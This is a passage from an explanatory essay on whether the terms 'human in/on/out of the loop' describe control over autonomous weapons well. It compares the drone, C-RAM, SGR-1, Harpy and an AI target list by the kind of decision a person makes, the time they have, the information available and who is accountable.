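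Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* says categories are useful because they let military planners, lawmakers and human rights groups treat different weapons differently. Human Rights Watch did this in 2012, when it left drones with a human in the loop out of its proposed ban. A continuous scale would have made it harder to say where the ban began.

Critics also find the words hard to give up. Neslage, in a law article about autonomous weapons, explains meaningful human control by whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of the loop". DiNapoli notes that Crootof and her colleagues still write about "complex human-in-the-loop systems". DiNapoli himself grants that the concept "undoubtedly has appeal" and that loops may be useful for describing a single, isolated cycle of decisions.

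The best argument for keeping the old words is that they mark a difference anyone can check. An inspector could present a weapon with a target on a firing range and tell the operator not to touch the controls. If the weapon fires, the operator has a veto at most; if it waits, it needs approval. Meaningful control can't be tested this way, because the inspector would first have to know how much information and time the operator needs. Two inspectors could examine the same Harpy, one using ICRAC's conditions and the other Horowitz and Scharre's, and reach opposite conclusions.

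The critics can reply that the test is easy only because it leaves out the hard questions, such as how carefully the operator looks at each target.

More people probably recognise the words than understand them. The European Commission's experts used "on the loop" for someone who can intervene during a system's design, and psychologists use "out of the loop" for a pilot who has lost track of the autopilot. Plain verbs would be clearer. "A person must approve each target" is only two words longer than "human in the loop", and it specifies what the person decides.

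So the defence shows that any replacement should keep the distinction between approval and veto, which "meaningful" and "mindful" both blur. It is a weaker argument for keeping the metaphor, since people can make the same distinction without mentioning a loop.

### Five cases compared

The table below describes five cases using the questions that critics say the vocabulary merges. The SGR-1 sentry gun has two rows because it reportedly has two modes.

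| Case and usual label | The person's decision | Approval or veto | Time | Information | Who could answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone: in the loop | To fire this missile at this target | Approval | Sometimes hours of watching, sometimes much less | Live video and intelligence reports | The crew and the commander who authorised the strike |
| C-RAM with a supervisor: on the loop | Whether to stop the gun from firing at this object | Veto | About half a second, according to Singer | The computer's classification and the radar data | The operator, or whoever chose the gun's settings |
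| SGR-1 waiting for a command: in the loop | To fire at this person | Approval | Possibly long enough to question the person | The sensors and the person's answers | The soldier who gave the command, and any superior who ordered it |
| SGR-1 in its reported automatic mode: on or out of the loop | To switch the gun to this mode | Veto at most | Unknown | The same sensors, if a soldier is watching | Whoever ordered the switch |
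| Harpy: out of the loop | To launch it at any matching radar in this area | Approval of the launch, then no veto | As long as the planning allows, but none once it finds a radar | What the staff knew about the area before launch | The commander who launched it |
| Approved AI target list: in the loop | To accept this name | Approval | 20 seconds a name in one Israeli officer's account, which the army rejects | The software's suggestion and anything else the officer checks | The officer who approved the name, and superiors who set the pace |

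The drone crew, the soldier at the SGR-1 and the officer with the list are all in the loop, although the crew may have watched a house for hours and the officer may have spent 20 seconds on a name. The label also does not show where the target came from. The crew may have found it themselves, while the officer received it from software.

A commander who launches a Harpy is out of the loop but may have spent a day studying the area, far longer than the officer spent on each name. That doesn't make the Harpy safer, because the commander doesn't know which radar it will choose and can't call off the attack once it has chosen. The officer at least knows whose name is on the list. The Harpy ranks higher on time spent and the list ranks higher on how specific the decision was, but the terms "in" and "out" of the loop allow only one ranking.

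Accounts of the C-RAM disagree about whether its operator approves or vetoes its fire, probably because, as DiNapoli writes, the gun can run with a human directly involved, supervising, or outside the process. If so, a table of weapons needs three rows for it, one for each mode. The Korean SGR-1 is a simpler case of the same problem, and Scharre and Horowitz found equally conflicting reports about it. Even if both guns have a human on the loop, a mistaken burst from the SGR-1 hits a person, while one from the C-RAM usually hits nothing.

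The labels also may not reflect the effects of a change in an army's procedures. If the officer with the list had half an hour for each name instead of 20 seconds, far more mistakes might come to light, but the human would still be "in the loop". If the C-RAM's operator had to approve every shot, the human would move from "on the loop" to "in the loop", but some incoming shells would land before the operator could approve a shot.
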